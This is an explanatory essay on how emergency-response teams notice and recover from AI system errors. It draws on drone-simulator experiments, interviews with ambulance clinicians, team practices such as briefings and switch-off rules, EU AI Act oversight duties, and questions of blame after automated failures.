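Each mission after the first had two failures. In one, the pilot's or photographer's screen lost information such as height and speed, and a colleague had to supply it. In the other, the "AI" itself asked the same question repeatedly, left a target before the photographer had finished, or kept adjusting its height for the wrong target. The team then had to work out what the pilot had misunderstood and correct it before time ran out.

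The researchers sorted the teams into three groups by how well they did, then counted how often team members volunteered or requested information. The table gives the messages per minute for the best and worst groups:

| Situation | Volunteered, best teams | Volunteered, worst teams | Requested, best teams | Requested, worst teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 1.18 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
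| Screen failure | 1.59 | 1.42 | 1.22 | 1.35 |
| Pilot failure | 2.04 | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.39 |

All the teams communicated more when something failed. The worst teams reacted similarly to both kinds of failure, while the best teams did considerably more when the pilot itself was at fault. The best teams both asked more questions and volunteered more information, although Harrison and colleagues had expected good teams to ask fewer questions as they volunteered more. The groups did not differ significantly in their total number of messages.

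This doesn't show that the extra communication caused the recoveries. The researchers grouped the teams partly by how many failures they overcame, and a capable team may both communicate well and solve problems quickly for the same reasons. The counts also included the pilot's messages, so when the pilot failed by repeating a question, each repetition counted as a request and made up some of the increase.

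Demir, McNeese and Cooke, in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, studied how teams' communication patterns changed over time. Teams with the real AI pilot settled into a rigid routine, and novice teams were erratic. The teams that coped best with failures were in between. They had a routine but could abandon it when it stopped working. The study also found that one member could gradually change how the others communicated, as when a passive pilot made the whole team more passive.

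In the flood room, it would therefore help if the forecaster said "the gauge has sent nothing for 20 minutes" before the manager asked for a reading. If the pump software starts sending pumps to the wrong district, waiting for its updates as usual won't help, and people should start both offering information and asking for it.

### Training teams to be interrupted

Ordinary training teaches a team the correct procedure, but the team may not know what to do if the first step is impossible. Perturbation training deliberately disrupts practice so that the team has to find a new way to coordinate. For example, an instructor might cut the link between the navigator and the pilot, so that messages have to go through the photographer. Practice in adapting matters more than the particular fault.

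In *Training Adaptive Teams*, Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010) tested this with 26 all-human teams in the drone simulator. Some teams received perturbation training, some had their members learn each other's jobs, and some drilled a standard procedure. The teams later flew three missions under conditions that none of them had practised. The perturbation-trained teams did significantly better than the others in two of the three. Teams whose members had learned each other's jobs had the highest average in the third, and the teams drilled in procedure adapted least well.

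This is good evidence that practising with disruptions helps people handle unfamiliar ones, at least in one simulator. It is weaker evidence about AI failures, because every pilot was human and a broken radio link is easier to notice than a plausible but wrong forecast.

A later experiment from the same research group did include a supposed AI pilot, again played by a person. Thirty teams received one of three kinds of training before flying missions with injected failures. In coordination training, the pilot asked for and supplied information at the right moments so that its teammates would learn to do the same. Calibration training taught people about the pilot's shortcomings to match their trust to what it could do. The third group had ordinary training.

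The teams trained in coordination volunteered more information relative to how much they requested, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. The teams trained in calibration reported steadier trust in the pilot but performed no better than the control group.

Steady trust can be useful, since someone who gives up on a system after one mistake loses its help for the rest of the night. But a questionnaire about trust doesn't show whether people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Knowing that the flood model ignores blocked channels helps little unless someone asks the field crew about the channel. If a control room has time for only one kind of training, the experiment's results support practising the exchange of information. Telling staff about the system's limits takes only a few minutes, though, so most teams could do both.

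### What ambulance crews say they need

Ambulance crews have a lot of practice acting on doubtful information. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American ambulance clinicians in 2025, and 19 said that passing information from emergency caller to crew was like a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people repeat it. One clinician had gone to several calls for abdominal pain and found the patient in cardiac arrest. Another described a radio call about an unresponsive patient, followed seconds later by a written note about seizures.

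Some services already use AI to interpret what callers say. One technician said it ends up asking a few basic questions. Crews usually respond to unreliable dispatch information by assessing every scene themselves, which is also a sensible way to treat AI output.

When handing over to hospital staff, crews report largely from memory or by a radio that may cut out under a bridge, and they depend on the nurse taking them seriously. An AI transcript might help, but clinicians worried about bad audio and errors in the data they entered. Nineteen of the 25 raised concerns about AI accuracy.

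Crews also differ in how they prepare for calls and learn from them. One paramedic advised talking to a new partner early in the shift about how each likes to work. Some crews discuss difficult calls afterwards and others don't, so a lesson about a misleading dispatch note may never reach anyone beyond the two people on the call. Skipping these discussions is a missed opportunity, because Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined results from 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about a quarter on average.

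Nine participants said that under stress, people fall back on their training. If that is right, a crew treating a patient needs a familiar step, such as checking the pulse by hand when the monitor's advice doesn't fit the patient. Telling them to "stay alert to AI errors" would be poor advice, because their attention is already on the patient.

Hou and colleagues recommend software that makes fewer demands on crews during the most serious calls, keeps its core functions working without a connection, and alerts crews when a function fails. Nobody has yet tested these proposals in ambulances. Almost half the participants were basic-level technicians with an average of 2.4 years' experience, and most of the discussion was about AI systems the participants had only imagined. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how information gets lost today than of how crews would behave with AI.

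### Five practices for the control room

Emergency services and airlines already use several practices that could help with AI failures. The evidence for these practices varies considerably and comes mostly from settings without AI.

A **shared briefing** at the start of the flood shift could take two minutes. The forecaster would explain what the model is predicting, which gauges it depends on and what it can't detect, and the manager would name the person who will compare the forecast with reports from outside. Lorelei Lingard and colleagues (2008) observed 172 operations before and after surgical teams started using a checklist to guide a short briefing. Communication failures fell from an average of 3.95 per operation to 1.31. The study had no separate control group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed. The advice to include the AI system's weak points in the briefing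 is untested.

In **closed-loop communication**, the receiver repeats a message and the sender confirms it. Ibrahim Abd El-Shafy and colleagues (2018) reviewed recordings of 89 emergencies involving injured children and found that staff completed closed-loop orders 3.6 times as quickly as other orders. Staff may have closed the loop more often on urgent or simple orders, which could explain part of the difference.

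When a team member repeats a message back and the sender confirms it, the exchange checks only that the message was heard correctly. If an AI system wrongly reports that Mill Lane is clear, the team can repeat and confirm the report without noticing the mistake. The repeated message should therefore include the source, as in "Mill Lane clear on the map, nobody has looked."

A team can also assign someone to **doubt the system**. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) tested assigned dissent more generally, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups whose members really disagreed were less biased in their search for information than groups with an assigned devil's advocate, probably because people can tell when a colleague's objections are assigned.

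Giving the doubter claims to check may work better, though this still needs a trial. Every half hour, the radio operator could choose one claim on the flood map and ask someone outside to check it. He wouldn't need to disagree with anybody, and the answer would be evidence. He should choose the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, such as that an evacuation route is dry. In the Chinese ship case, this job would have meant asking early who had identified the cargo.

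The team should agree **when to switch the system off** before anyone is tired or committed to its forecast. Suppose field crews check the map at four places every hour. In normal conditions the map is wrong at 5% of places, but tonight it might be wrong at half of them. If errors at different places are independent, two possible rules would work like this:

| Switch off if the map is wrong at | Chance of stopping a sound system in one hour | Chance of stopping a failing one in one hour |
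|---|---|---|
| One or more places | 19% | 94% |
| Two or more places | 1.4% | 69% |

During a ten-hour storm, the first rule would stop a working system 87% of the time, and the second would do so 13% of the time. The second rule takes longer to catch a failing system, but it would catch about 90% of them by the end of the second hour. A reasonable compromise is to stop using the map for evacuation routes after one error and switch it off after two. These numbers are invented, and real errors tend to cluster because one blocked river can make the map wrong about several streets.

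Switching a system off can cause other failures, so the National Academies committee recommends recording in advance which other processes depend on it. If the ambulance software takes its road closures from the flood map, the dispatcher has to know when the map is switched off. The team also needs a rule for switching a system back on, because otherwise someone may do so as soon as the screen looks normal.

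Finally, teams can hold **drills without the AI system**. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away some of the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls quite well, even those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. A flood drill should therefore make the forecaster estimate the peak from rainfall and gauge readings, which is harder to arrange than practising how to start the pumps by hand but probably more useful.

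Surprise also matters in training. In a 2018 simulator study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots who had practised with unpredictable, varied problems handled an unexpected one better than pilots who had practised with predictable ones. This fits the results of perturbation training. An announced drill in which the map goes blank teaches people to work without the map, but doesn't teach them to notice when it has stopped updating.

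*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests a way to find material for such drills. Designers draw a diagram of every point where a person and the AI system exchange information, then ask how each exchange could fail. In the paper's invented example, software advises air traffic controllers on the order of landings. It might change its recommendation too often, or give one that takes too long to understand. The controller could then ignore the software for good, even when it is right, or follow its advice without understanding it. The method has not yet been properly tested, and it can't list failures that nobody imagines. The National Academies committee therefore also recommends a repository where users record odd behaviour, which would supply the drills with real failures.

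### What European rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act counts software as high-risk if it prioritises emergency calls, dispatches crews or triages emergency patients. Its makers have to design it so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
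- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that names a nurse as overseer but forbids her to switch off the software would not meet this requirement.

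These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act does not cover military systems.

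Aviation has more detailed guidance. In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes cooperation, in which the AI system carries out preassigned tasks, from collaboration, in which people and the system solve problems together and can change who does what. Under the agency's objectives, designers should build systems that strengthen the user's situation awareness, support shared awareness, and request a cross-check when procedures require a person to validate a decision. In an abnormal situation, the system should share its diagnosis, its proposed solution and the expected consequences.

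These objectives fit the drone experiments well, because a system that met them would provide information without being asked. They leave most of the work to the designer, whereas the AI Act also relies on the overseer to resist overreliance. Being aware of a bias doesn't remove it, and neither document gives experimental evidence that its requirements help people catch more errors. Both are best read as minimum conditions for oversight.

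### Blame without control

Nine of the 25 ambulance clinicians worried about who would be liable if AI advice harmed a patient. One said that if a recommended protocol was wrong, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it."

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest person can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, after which much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes.

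Ben Green (2022) makes a broader objection after examining 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people often can't do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, a review by Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), connects the two problems in a sequence. An organisation gives people a passive monitoring job, they lose track of the situation, and under pressure they approve whatever the system recommends, which makes responsibility hard to assign. Each step is plausible, but the review summarises earlier research and does not test the sequence.

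A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows why blame is hard to divide. An Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

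Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But Uber had given one person a long, dull monitoring job of a kind people are known to do badly, and only she received a criminal penalty.

Removing the overseer would not solve this, because a person on the spot can easily catch some errors. It makes more sense to check whether the job is possible before assigning it. Suppose a dispatcher has to approve 120 ambulance decisions an hour, and calling a crew to check a road takes two minutes. Even if she did nothing else, she could check only 30 of them. If she approves a route into floodwater, an inquiry should ask why she chose not to check that one, but also who decided that one person could oversee all 120.
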